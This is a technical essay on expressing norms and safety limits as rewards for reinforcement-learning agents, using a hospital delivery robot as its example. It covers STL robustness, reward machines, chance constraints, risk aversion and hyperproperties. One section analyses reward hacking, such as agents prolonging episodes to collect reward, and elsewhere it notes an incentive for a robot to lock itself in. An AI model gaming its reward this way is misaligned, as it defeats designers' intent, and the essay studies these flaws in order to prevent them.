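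To estimate $P$, Lin and colleagues sample 1,000 trajectories for the car and combine them with the recorded movements of the vehicles around it. This is too slow to run while the car is driving, so they fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to up to 10,000 precomputed examples per predicate. The fitted model returns a score in about 4 milliseconds, and on held-out data the score's sign was almost always correct.

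For most predicates, the new scores vary much more than scores from hand-written distance functions. For the shared-lane predicate, the variance rose from 0.017 to 0.60. But greater variance doesn't by itself make a score more accurate. The forecast also assumes that the car picks its end states at random from a fixed range, which no sensible controller would do. The new scores are also less suited to norms about harm, because a robot that has bumped a patient gets a mild score if it is already rolling away and the violation will soon be over.

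### Why the learner needs a memory

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas robustness is a minimum or maximum over a run. Robustness also depends on the past. For "always a metre away", the past matters only through the lowest margin so far, and one stored number is enough. Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors for graded formulas store minimums of this kind. Time-bounded norms inside other norms need more. Take "whenever you come within a metre of a patient, back off within three seconds":

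$$\mathsf{G}\,\big(d < 1 \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{[0,3]}\,(d \ge 1)\big)$$

Whether a step at 0.9 metres is acceptable depends on when the robot came so close.

Aksaray and colleagues solved this by building a new model in which each state is the sequence of the last $\tau$ states of the old one, with $\tau$ long enough to evaluate the part of the formula inside the outermost "always" or "eventually". Wang and colleagues describe and extend this construction. With half-second steps, the back-off rule needs sequences of seven states. If the robot can stay put or move in four directions on a floor plan with 400 positions, the new model has up to $400 \times 5^6 = 6.25$ million states. With steps of a tenth of a second, it has up to about $4 \times 10^{23}$. Including the patients' positions would increase both numbers.

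The smooth approximation then turns the minimum or maximum into a sum. For "eventually", the agent maximises the expected sum of $e^{\beta\rho_t}$ over the steps, where $\rho_t$ is the robustness of the inner formula at step $t$. For "always", it maximises the expected sum of $-e^{-\beta\rho_t}$. These sums omit the logarithm in the smooth formula, which doesn't affect the ranking of single runs but changes the ranking of policies, because averaging exponentials gives extreme runs far more weight.

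The two policies that averaged 0.07 and 0.25 illustrate this. Suppose a single step decides each run, and $\beta = 10$. Under "always", the policies score about −1.1 and −74, so the policy that complies on 90% of runs now wins. Under "eventually", they score about 2.5 and 11,000, so the policy that complies half the time wins by more than before. The approximation therefore favors cautious policies for prohibitions and risky ones for goals. This may suit a hospital, but it is an unplanned side effect of the approximation.

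Wang and colleagues apply the same approximation to the probability that a run tolerates a given delay, and state that the approximate policy converges to the correct one as $\beta$ grows. This does not seem true in general. For "eventually", each time step contributes $e^{\beta}$ if the robot succeeds at that step and 1 if it doesn't, so for every $\beta$ the agent maximises the expected number of successful steps. A policy that succeeds for one step on 90% of runs then scores lower than one that succeeds for ten steps on half of them.

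### Timers instead of histories

Bozkurt and colleagues (August 2026) replace the stored history with a reward machine with timers. For the back-off rule, the machine only needs to track how long ago each unresolved close approach began.

1. They translate the STL formula into a timed automaton that can split into copies, all of which must succeed. When the robot comes too close to a patient, one copy starts a three-second timer and another goes on watching for later approaches.
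2. A list stores the timer and the current location of each copy, and the agent sees the list as part of its state.
3. At each step, the machine pays a reward in proportion to the share of copies in accepting locations.
4. To reward some margin, they treat each reading as if it were noisy, so that a robot near a boundary counts as partly inside and partly outside.

In the worked example, the agent must stay between positions 3 and 5, or return within one time unit after leaving. At position 3.1, the machine counts the agent as 60% inside. Half of the remaining 40% goes to a new timer and the other half to the copy that keeps monitoring the position. That leaves 80% in accepting locations, so the reward for the step is 0.08 instead of the full 0.1. The noise function is clipped, so any position at least half a unit inside the boundary counts as fully inside, and extra margin doesn't increase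 the reward.

Their guarantee is that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. This is limited because a return of 1 requires full reward at every step. In a task such as "reach the door", a robot that starts away from the door gets no reward at its starting location, so its return is below 1 however well it does. The guarantee is therefore best suited to pure prohibitions.

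The experiments used five simulated environments, from the cart and pole to a robotic hand. In each, the agent had to move a signal $x$ above 3 and then below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required $x$ to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit. The best possible robustness was 1.5, because the midpoint between 3 and 6 is 1.5 from either limit. The comparison agents got robustness itself as their reward at every step. Some saw the last 5, 50 or 500 readings, and others had a recurrent network to form their own memory. Each method was trained for 400,000 steps with five random seeds.

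On the easier task, agents with the reward machine soon satisfied the formula on every run, and they beat the comparison agents in every environment except one with a robot arm, where the others were competitive. On the harder task, the comparison agents did much worse, while the reward-machine agents still satisfied the formula on all or nearly all runs. A version without the simulated noise complied about as often but usually with thinner margins, so the graded part of the reward increased the margin but hardly affected how often agents complied. Because the methods differed in both memory and reward, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the timers. The published averages also count every negative score as zero, which hides how badly the failing agents did.

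The list of timers had room for 50 entries. If the list is full, the machine discards new entries and the agent permanently loses the reward attached to them. A robot crossing a busy waiting room might reach such a limit if it has a separate deadline for each patient it has crowded.

### A tube around a compliant path

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, remove the formula from the learning problem altogether. Before training, a separate program computes a spatiotemporal tube, a region that changes over time, such that every run inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$, the reward at each step is

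$$k\,\big(r(t) - \lVert x_t - c(t)\rVert\big)$$

with $k$ a positive constant. It is positive inside the tube and largest at the centre. The agent needs no history, only the current time added to its state.

They tested the method in September 2026 on three systems.

| System | Length of task | Computing the tube | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot visiting two regions among obstacles | 35 s | about 1 minute | about 1 hour |
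| Cart that swings up a pole, then visits two regions | 20 s | about 25 seconds | about 15 minutes |
| Spacecraft approaching a target | 15 s | 0.91 seconds | about 15 minutes |

Unlike earlier tube-based controllers, theirs keeps motor force within limits. But the cart briefly left its tube between seconds 10 and 12, when it was meant to hold a position. Leaving the tube does not always violate the formula, since a tube can be narrower than the formula requires. The researchers present the smooth recovery as an advantage, but acknowledge that leaving the tube could cause a collision where safety is critical. They don't report how often the trained policies satisfied their formulas.

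The excursion is expected because the reward is a sum over time steps. With a tube of radius 1 metre, 100 steps, $k = 1$ and no discount, a robot that stays 0.9 metres from the centre throughout earns 10 and is certain to comply. A robot that stays at the centre for 90 steps and spends the other ten 1 metre outside the tube earns 80. For box-shaped tubes, the reward also adds the margins across dimensions, so a well-balanced pole can offset a cart that is out of place, at a rate that depends on constants the designer chose. Ordinary robustness prevents this offsetting because it takes the minimum margin.

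The tube also fixes in advance where the robot should be at each moment. A formula may allow either of two intermediate targets, as the spacecraft's formula did, but a tube commits the agent to one. The robot would need a new tube each time patients wandered through the corridor, and Jagabathula and colleagues leave dynamic environments to future work.

### Learning three motorway rules

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses robustness to address a weakness of motion planners. A planner that looks two seconds ahead can comply at every moment and still drive into a situation where a violation is inevitable. For example, a car is overtaking a long truck when a "no overtaking" sign comes within the planner's range, and the car no longer has room to get back into the right lane.

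Huang and colleagues wrote three German motorway rules in STL: keep a safe distance, do not drive faster than the traffic on your left, and stay in the rightmost lane at a "no overtaking" sign. In ordinary actor-critic learning, one network chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts future reward. Their method kept the critic but replaced the first network with a conventional planner, which generates feasible two-second trajectories and picks one partly by the critic's prediction. The reward was the rule's robustness plus a bonus for progress, weighted 10 to 8.

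The training data were 100 scenes from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings did not include any "no overtaking" signs, so the researchers added one to each scene. Each rule had its own training phase of 20,000 steps.

For the sign rule, robustness alone began to fall 50 metres before the sign, the range set for detecting it. The critic's prediction began to fall about 70 metres before it, and sooner in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs time to move over. At 25 metres per second, the extra 20 metres add 0.8 seconds of warning. For the safe-distance rule, the critic marked larger areas behind other vehicles as dangerous. Its predictions for the third rule, which depends most on what other drivers do, remained erratic.

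These results come from maps of predicted values and from training curves. Huang and colleagues publish no violation rates for the trained system or for the planner without a critic, so the study shows that a critic can learn to anticipate a violation, but not how many violations this prevents. They also rank the rules, with safe distance first, but they trained and examined each rule separately, so they did not test the ranking.

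They argue for robustness over true-or-false rules because drivers sometimes deviate reasonably, for instance by speeding briefly to avoid an obstacle. But robustness gives the same score to a driver who exceeds the limit by 10 kilometres per hour to avoid a crash and to one who does so out of impatience. To score them differently, the formula has to include the excuse as an exception.

### Whether agents exploit robustness

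Robustness appealed to researchers partly because it might prevent reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) gives this as a reason to replace hand-made rewards with the robustness of a formula, and Kapoor and colleagues repeat it. The argument works when a complete run gets a single score, because a positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. The guarantee no longer holds once an agent adds up scores over many steps or averages them over many runs.

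None of these experiments documents an agent that exploited a robustness reward outright, but this is weak reassurance. Several of them report no violation rates, and an agent that built up needless margin would have counted as a success. Huang and colleagues ran into a related problem. With robustness as the only reward, the critic's predictions fell as the car approached its destination, because fewer steps remained to collect reward. An agent with a positive score at every step gains by taking longer, as the merchant did when a restraining bolt rewarded it for complying. Huang and colleagues added the progress bonus to fix this problem.

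The closest thing to an exploit involves the rewards a reward machine gives rather than robustness. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL formulas as the events that move a reward machine between states. On a 12×12 grid where an agent had to fetch a key and open a door, five agents with the machine averaged 27 steps, compared with 926 for five without it. On a 7×7 grid, the two groups did equally well.

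In the cart-pole task, the cart had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. The machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after the visit to A, and 10 in B. Some agents reached A and stayed on the left for the rest of the episode, finishing with about 800 points, against about 3,000 for those that went on to B. They had settled on the reward of 2 per step before discovering the larger one. They were not gaming the reward, since B would have given them five times as much per step.

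The researchers fixed this with another STL formula, which describes being stuck:

$$\mathsf{F}_{[100,200]}\,\mathsf{G}_{[0,300]}\,(x<0)$$

The formula holds if the cart, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200, stays on the left for 300 steps. A second machine ended the episode whenever the formula became true. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000 points. The researchers used STL here to describe a failure they had already seen, and they needed only the formula's true-or-false value.

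## Norms about risk: probability thresholds against expected reward

A reward can measure how likely the robot is to collide. If the only reward is −1 for the first collision, which ends the shift, then without discounting a policy's expected return is minus its probability of colliding, just as it was for entries to the isolation room. A robot that collides on one shift in 500 has an expected return of −0.002.

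The hospital's norm is that this probability be at most one in a thousand. Maximising the reward makes the probability as small as possible, which the norm doesn't require and which may mean leaving the robot on its charger. Under the norm, as long as the probability stays within the limit, the robot's behaviour can depend on other considerations, such as how many deliveries it makes.

### Writing the probability into the formula

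LTL has no symbol for a probability. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds one. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, define it with two kinds of formula. A path formula describes a run, using operators such as "next" and "until". A state formula describes a state, and the one that matters here is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge q}(\varphi)$$

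It holds in a state if, under the robot's policy, the runs that start there satisfy the path formula $\varphi$ with total probability at least $q$. With a time bound on "always", the collision norm for a shift of 5,000 steps becomes

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.999}(\mathsf{G}_{\le 5000}\,\neg\mathit{collision})$$

This is a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a bad event to stay below a stated limit. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, requiring at least a 90% probability that no failure occurs within 10 steps. The formula is true or false of a policy, not of a single shift.

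Some versions of PCTL also quantify over policies. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has separate operators for the highest and the lowest probability that any policy can produce. The robot will comply whatever policy it learns if the highest collision probability is within the limit, and no training can make it comply if the lowest is above the limit.

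Probability operators can also be nested. The hospital could require that, with probability 0.99, the robot never enter a state from which its risk of colliding in the next ten steps exceeds one in a thousand. Finding a policy that satisfies formulas like this is hard. According to Ohlmann and colleagues' review, the problem is NP-complete for deterministic policies without memory, but some PCTL formulas require both memory and randomness, even without nesting. When policies may use both, it is an open question, according to the same review, whether the problem is decidable for PCTL itself. They call the general problem undecidable in their introduction, but the known proofs concern slightly richer logics, including one with step bounds on "until".

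The collision limit alone is much easier. If the state records the step number, the norm only limits the probability of ever reaching certain bad states, and linear programming finds a policy for any list of such limits in polynomial time. Ohlmann and colleagues also solve a fragment with nested probabilities by replacing the global requirement with linear inequalities on single transitions. For the collision limit, such inequalities would amount to a risk budget. For example, a robot allowed a 0.1% risk of collision may pass through a door that leads equally often to a quiet corridor, where its remaining risk is 0.02%, and a busy one, where it is 0.18%, because the two average 0.1%.

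Reinforcement learning researchers more often write a risk limit as a constrained MDP, which has a reward $R$ and a separate cost $C$:

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The hospital's problem has this form if $R$ counts deliveries, $C$ is 1 at the first collision, the shift ends at that collision, nothing is discounted, and $d = 0.001$.

### Why no score for runs can express a limit

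The collision limit breaks the independence axiom, so no expected score can rank policies by it. Subramani and colleagues prove this directly, with a choice between two actions and a threshold of one half. Their argument carries over to the hospital. Let $f$ be any score for whole shifts, and suppose that shifts differ only in whether they include a collision. A policy with collision probability $p$ has the expected score

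$$(1-p)\,f(\mathit{clean}) + p\,f(\mathit{collision})$$

Under the norm, collision probabilities of $p = 0$ and $p = 0.0005$ are equally good because both are within the limit. Their expected scores are equal only if $f(\mathit{clean}) = f(\mathit{collision})$, but then every policy has the same score, including one that collides on every shift. If $f$ gives collisions a lower score, $p = 0$ scores higher than $p = 0.0005$, so the ranking still favours less risk below the limit.

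The proof holds for any $f$, so it covers reward machines with any amount of memory, the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, and expected robustness. Extra memory solved the problem with the disinfection norm because that norm depends on the history of each run. It doesn't help with a risk limit, which depends on how often different runs occur, because no record kept within a run contains that information.

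Applying a function after taking the expectation works. Subramani and colleagues use a function that is 1 when the expected return reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. This definition is correct, but it would give a learning algorithm little guidance, because a robot that collides on half its shifts scores the same as one just over the limit.

### A fast route and a slow route

Suppose the robot can work a shift by a fast route, with 12 deliveries and a collision risk of 0.2%, or by a slow one, with 9 deliveries and a risk of 0.05%. (These are averages that already allow for shifts a collision cuts short.) If it takes the fast route on a fraction $\lambda$ of shifts, its overall risk meets the limit exactly when

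$$0.2\lambda + 0.05(1-\lambda) = 0.1$$

so $\lambda = 1/3$. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route one time in three and averages 10 deliveries.

Now replace the limit with a penalty for each collision, measured in deliveries.

| Penalty | Always fast | Always slow | Fast one time in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 7.5 | 7 |

No Markov reward can make the mixture better than both routes, as with the coin toss between two wards. At a penalty of 2,000, the mixture only ties with both routes and with every other mixture, including the forbidden ones. If an engineer raised the penalty whenever the measured risk was too high and lowered it otherwise, the penalty would settle near 2,000 and the robot would switch between always taking the fast route and always taking the slow one.

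The mixture is an odd way to obey a safety norm, though. On one shift in three, the robot sets off knowing that its risk is twice the limit. The formula permits this because it applies at the start of the shift, before the robot picks a route. A hospital that objects can apply the limit after the choice:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}\big(\mathsf{X}\,\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.999}(\mathsf{G}_{\le 4999}\,\neg\mathit{collision})\big)$$

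If the first step shows which route the robot has taken, this rules out the fast route. The robot should then always go slowly, and any penalty above 2,000 has the same effect.

In this example, the advantage of a constraint over a penalty depends on whether the hospital accepts the lottery. In other cases, a constraint can have an advantage even if the hospital refuses lotteries. Suppose there is also a middle route with 9.5 deliveries and a risk of exactly 0.1%. A hospital that refuses lotteries would choose it, since it is the most productive single route within the limit. But no penalty makes it the best. At a penalty of 2,000 it scores 7.5, against 8 for each of the other two routes, and at any other penalty one of those two beats it by more.

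### Maximising one formula subject to another

A similar problem arises in temporal logic when one formula combines a goal with a safety requirement. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, describe an agent that should reach a target and avoid unsafe states. One action is always safe and reaches the target half the time. The other succeeds 60% of the time and ends in an unsafe state the other 40%. The formula $(\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{unsafe}) \wedge (\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{target})$ is violated equally by a run that safely misses the target and a run that ends in an unsafe state. The risky action is therefore best under this formula, because it satisfies it in 60% of runs, compared with 50% for the safe action.

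Wagner and colleagues separate the two requirements by having the agent maximise the probability of reaching the target while keeping the probability of avoiding unsafe states at 0.9 or higher. The best policy takes the risky action with probability 1/4. It stays safe with probability $1 - 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.9$ and reaches the target with probability 0.525.

The method covers any objective and constraint that a finite automaton can recognise on infinite runs. When the transition probabilities are known, it works as follows.

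1. Pair the environment with an automaton for the objective and one for the constraint, as in Le and colleagues' construction.
2. Find the maximal end components, the largest regions in which the agent can stay for ever.
3. Set up a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of settling in each region and of leaving it by each exit. What flows into a region must equal what settles there plus what leaves.
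4. Maximise the probability of settling where the agent can satisfy the objective, while keeping the probability of satisfying the constraint at or above its threshold.

There is always a best policy that chooses randomly at the start between two stationary policies and then keeps to that choice. In an example adapted from Wagner and colleagues, a robot can circle in a ward for ever or leave by a one-way door. The objective is to circle for ever, but the constraint requires the robot to leave with probability at least 0.9. A stationary policy with any positive chance of leaving on each lap eventually leaves with probability 1, so it never meets the objective. A robot that decides once, at the start, can leave with probability 0.9 and circle for ever with probability 0.1. Wagner and colleagues conclude that solving a series of discounted constrained problems won't reliably lead to the best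 policy, because each of those problems has a stationary solution. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, the random choice is unnecessary.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from experience and solves the linear program using those estimates. Wagner and colleagues prove that the shortfall in safety and the loss in performance both converge to zero as experience accumulates. They state no requirement that the risk limit leave some slack, though one seems necessary. If the lowest achievable risk exactly equaled a limit of 0.1%, a slightly higher estimate would leave the program with no solution. Ohlmann and colleagues do assume slack. They guarantee that their method finds a policy only if some policy would still satisfy the formula after a small increase in every threshold. Wagner and colleagues' convergence result also covers only the final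 policy. While learning, the robot has to try every action in every state repeatedly, including actions that cause collisions.

Wagner and colleagues also translate the constrained problem into average reward. Using Le and colleagues' translation separately for the objective and the constraint fails, because each reward machine rewards only its own fixed routine. If the robot must disinfect infinitely often and recharge infinitely often, a policy that alternates between the two can satisfy both formulas but get no reward from at least one machine. The corrected translation adds actions that let the agent announce which region it will settle in, and both machines give reward if both formulas can be satisfied there. The paper is purely theoretical.

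### Risk aversion

A designer may want caution without a fixed limit. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that earns 5 for certain with one that earns 11 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many people would take the sure 5. Economists usually model this preference with a concave utility function, under which each further unit adds less utility than the one before. With the square root as the utility function, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

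Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot express a risk-averse utility. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions the same way, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. So no Markov reward can have a return equal to the logarithm of another's, or to any other standard risk-averse function of it.

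This is because the right choice can depend on past earnings. A robot that has already earned 100 and faces the same two options compares $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$ with $\tfrac12\sqrt{100}+\tfrac12\sqrt{111} \approx 10.27$, so it should now gamble. A Markov reward assigns the same value to the next delivery regardless of how many came before.

The theorem also covers sequences that the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can have only one history, a designer can transform the returns at will. They reply that this takes detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would not carry over to another. But the exception suggests a more general fix, which is to include the total reward so far, $g$, in the state and give $\sqrt{g+r}-\sqrt{g}$ instead of $r$ at each step. Without a discount, these rewards add up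 to the square root of the final total. Remembering the total is therefore enough to express this kind of risk aversion, but no amount of memory is enough to express a probability limit.

Conditional value at risk lies between a probability threshold and expected reward. At a level of 1%, it is the average loss over the worst 1% of shifts. Suppose a light robot causes a bump with a loss of 1 on 10% of shifts, while a heavy robot causes an injury with a loss of 50 on 0.1% of shifts.

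| Measure | Light robot | Heavy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any harm | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of shifts | 1 | 5 |

Only the last measure favours the light robot. No expected score can reproduce its ranking of all policies. A robot that causes a loss of 1 on 1% of shifts and one that does so on every shift both get a value of 1, while a harmless robot gets 0, so the threshold argument applies again. Finding the best policy is easier, because for a loss $L$ and a level $\alpha$ the measure equals

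$$\min_c\;\Big(c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\big]\Big)$$

For a fixed $c$, the bracket is an expected score, which a reward can express if the state records the loss so far. The designer can search over $c$ and train an ordinary agent for each value.

### How long the limit lasts

A risk limit means little without a time period. If a robot's collision risk is 0.01% in each hour, its risk over 10,000 hours is $1-0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63%, and on an endless run a collision is certain. The robot therefore violates "always safe with probability at least 0.99" if the requirement has no time bound, but satisfies it over 100 hours.

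Nested operators can express a limit on the rate instead:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}\,\mathsf{G}\big(\neg\mathit{collision} \rightarrow \mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.9999}(\mathsf{G}_{\le 1\,\mathrm{hour}}\,\neg\mathit{collision})\big)$$

At every moment without a collision, the robot's risk of colliding within the next hour must be at most 0.01%. The robot can always satisfy this norm and still be almost certain to collide eventually.

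A discount factor also sets a period over which risk is measured, but the hospital did not choose that period. If the first collision incurs a cost of 1, the expected discounted cost equals the probability of a collision before the end of a shift that has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, such a shift lasts about 100 steps on average, not 5,000. An engineer who caps the expected discounted cost at 0.001 would accept a collision risk of about one in 100,000 per step, or nearly 5% over the real shift. This mistake is easy to make because, as Wagner and colleagues note, research on safe reinforcement learning typically uses discounted costs.

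A cap on the expected number of collisions also differs from a cap on the probability of any collision. If a sensor fault on one shift in 2,000 makes the robot hit ten things, its probability of a collision is 0.05%, which is within the limit, but its expected number of collisions is 0.005, five times too high. The expected number is never lower than the probability, so capping it at the same value keeps the probability within the limit, though it is sometimes too strict. Capping the expected number may also suit the hospital better. Under a limit on the probability of any collision, once the robot has hit one bed, the shift already counts as one with a collision, so the norm gives the robot no reason to avoid the next bed.

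In the probabilistic version of STL that Dorsa Sadigh and Ashish Kapoor proposed in 2016, each basic predicate has its own probability, such as "with probability at least 0.999, the distance to the patient is now at least a metre". This suits a robot with noisy sensors, but meeting the requirement at each of a shift's 5,000 steps leaves the risk over the whole shift largely undetermined. The robot could come too close at some point on 99% of shifts if the errors at different steps are independent, or on as few as 0.1% if they all come from one badly fitted camera.

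### Safety limits and the law of negligence

Many safety rules are thresholds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most workers should ordinarily face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most an employer may impose on the public. A threshold suits a regulator because an inspector can check it without knowing what the risky activity is worth.

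Negligence law offers a different model. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden $B$ of a precaution with the probability $P$ of an accident times the loss $L$ it would cause. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

For the robot, the precaution is the slow route. Taking it means three fewer deliveries and lowers the collision risk by 0.15 percentage points, so the fast route is negligent if a collision is worse than losing 2,000 deliveries, the penalty at which the two routes tied. A reward that subtracts the true loss for each collision therefore applies Hand's formula to every choice the robot makes.

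Hand's formula can be stricter or more lenient than the hospital's limit. A robot with a risk of 0.05% is within the limit, but running it could still be negligent under the formula if a cheap mirror at a blind corner would halve the risk. If the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre, the burden of going slowly may be large enough to justify a risk of 0.2%, which is over the limit. The hospital would have to write an exception to allow this.

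Hand's formula requires a price for an injury and lets the hospital's savings offset the patients' harm, which is a serious objection to using it alone. But under a limit alone, an agent that maximises deliveries will use up the whole allowance whenever more risk allows more deliveries. The British regulator combines the two approaches. Below its upper limits, employers must still reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it treats the risk as broadly acceptable only at about one in a million. A designer could copy this by setting a constraint at the limit and also penalising each collision in the reward. This seems the best fit for the hospital too, though one limit for the whole shift would not determine whether patients in both wards face the same risk.

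### Whose probabilities count

Every number so far came from a model of the building. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines satisfaction of a PCTL formula only for a concrete model, one in which every uncertain parameter has a value. If the fast route's risk is 0.08% in the designer's model but 0.2% in the hospital, the robot will violate the formula in the hospital despite satisfying it in the model.

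The hospital could require compliance under the worst parameters it considers plausible, or average over them, and the two approaches can give different answers. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the risk is 0.05% and think there is a 10% chance that it is 1%. The average risk is 0.145%, which is over the limit, although they are 90% sure that the robot complies. Penalizing each collision takes only the average risk into account, so doubts about the model matter only as far as they change that average.

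Resolving such doubts by observation takes a long time. To be 95% confident that the risk is at most 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 shifts without a collision, which would take one robot nearly three years at three shifts a day. Until then, compliance depends partly on whose estimate of the risk the norm refers to. If it refers to the robot's own, a robot that underestimates the danger complies more easily than an accurate one, so the hospital has good reason to specify someone else's estimate.

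## Norms that no single course of events can break

The hospital's collision limit applies to the robot's policy as a whole, not to any single shift. Other norms also depend on facts outside the actual run, such as what the robot could have done, how it behaves on other shifts, what would otherwise have happened to a patient, or what the robot knew and was trying to do.

### Keeping the fire exit reachable

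Suppose two hospitals have the same floor plan, and in each the robot drives from a corridor into a storeroom and stays there. The storeroom door opens from both sides in the first hospital but locks behind the robot in the second. The two runs are identical in every state and action, but the robot can still reach the fire exit only in the first hospital. An LTL formula is true of both runs or of neither, and a reward function based on the run, however much memory it uses, gives both the same return.

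Branching-time logic can separate the two cases. Its best-known version, computation tree logic (CTL), puts a quantifier before each temporal operator: $\mathsf{A}$ for "on every run from here" and $\mathsf{E}$ for "on some run from here". The exit norm becomes

$$\mathsf{A}\mathsf{G}\;\mathsf{E}\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{exit}$$

The CTL formula AG EF exit says that whatever has happened so far, some continuation must lead to the exit. No LTL formula is equivalent to it. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so removing runs cannot make a true LTL formula false. Locking the storeroom door only removes runs, but it makes the CTL formula false.

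The formula still needs adjusting for a robot that follows a policy. If the quantifiers cover everything the robot could do, the second hospital breaks the norm just by having the storeroom, even if the robot never goes in. If they cover only what the robot's policy does, a robot that stays in the unlocked storeroom breaks the norm because it never leaves. The hospital wants the robot's own policy to avoid every state from which no policy could reach the exit. It can express this with the PCTL operator for the highest probability that any policy can achieve. This operator also lets the hospital set a threshold, whereas plain $\mathsf{E}\mathsf{F}$ would count a door that opens once in a million tries as a way out.

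Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal because they concern what is possible, not only what happens. They define a modal reward function $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,\tau)$, which depends on the environment's transition function $\tau$ as well as on the state and action. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does, since the designer can substitute that environment's $\tau$ and compute the rewards. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

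"Vacuous" means that one ordinary reward gives the right ranking everywhere, so the second part is true by definition. The substantive claim is that sensible instructions are not vacuous. The storeroom example supports this claim, because an ordinary reward has to penalise staying there in both hospitals or in neither.

This difficulty is serious only when the robot has no map and must discover which doors lock. Skalse and Abate object that an ordinary reward would require someone to list by hand every state from which the robot can get back, which is against the spirit of reinforcement learning. But if the floor plan is known, a simple graph search can make the list. The norm then becomes $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{reachable}$, an ordinary formula over a computed label, and a hospital group can rerun the search at each site.

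Skalse and Abate sketch a learning method for that case but have not implemented it. The agent learns a side task, here "get to the exit", alongside its main one. For each state, it estimates $V$, the best value it could achieve on the side task, without pursuing that task. The main reward $R$ then becomes $R \times \tanh(V)$. Since $\tanh$ of a large number is almost 1, deliveries earn nearly their full reward when $V$ is large. They earn nothing once the robot has cut itself off from the exit, because $V$ is then 0 and $\tanh(0)=0$.

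This formula has two problems. Suppose the exit is 20 steps away, the side task gives 1 for every step spent there, and its discount factor is 0.99. Then $V$ is about 82. If the robot has only a 5% chance of getting out, $V$ is still about 4, and $\tanh(4)$ is above 0.999, so the robot keeps nearly all its reward. Multiplying by zero also cancels penalties, so a robot that loses a point for every minute a delivery is late has an incentive to lock itself in. Subtracting a penalty for being cut off, instead of multiplying, would avoid this second problem. Skalse and Abate use subtraction in another example, where the penalty grows with how quickly the agent could reach an unsafe state.

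They also give a good reason for wanting such norms. A simulator may understate a danger, so a robot trained to avoid states from which it could quickly get into trouble should be safer in the real building than one trained only to avoid the trouble itself.

### Serving two wards alike

Suppose each shift brings one urgent request, from ward A or ward B, and any delivery within 30 minutes is acceptable. The table shows three robots' delivery times in minutes.

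| Robot | Request from ward A | Request from ward B | Serves the wards alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Slow | 25 | 25 | yes |
| Partial | 10 | 25 | no |

Every run of the partial robot is also a run of the quick robot or the slow one. So any test that checks runs one at a time and passes both fair robots must also pass the partial robot, which is unfair.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general definition of norms like this. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system has it if all the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system has it if the system's complete set of runs is one of those sets. For example, a limit of one second on the mean response time within each run is an ordinary property, but the same limit on the mean over all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable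 depends on the other runs. The hospital could also use an ordinary property if each shift brought dozens of requests from both wards. It could then require equal average waits within every shift, which a machine with counters can check. With one request per shift, the norm has to compare different shifts.

HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, adds quantifiers over runs to LTL. Each proposition carries a subscript for the run it describes. For the wards, with the request arriving at the first step:

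$$\forall \xi\,\forall \xi'.\;(\mathit{askA}_{\xi} \wedge \mathit{askB}_{\xi'}) \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{done}_{\xi} \leftrightarrow \mathit{done}_{\xi'})$$

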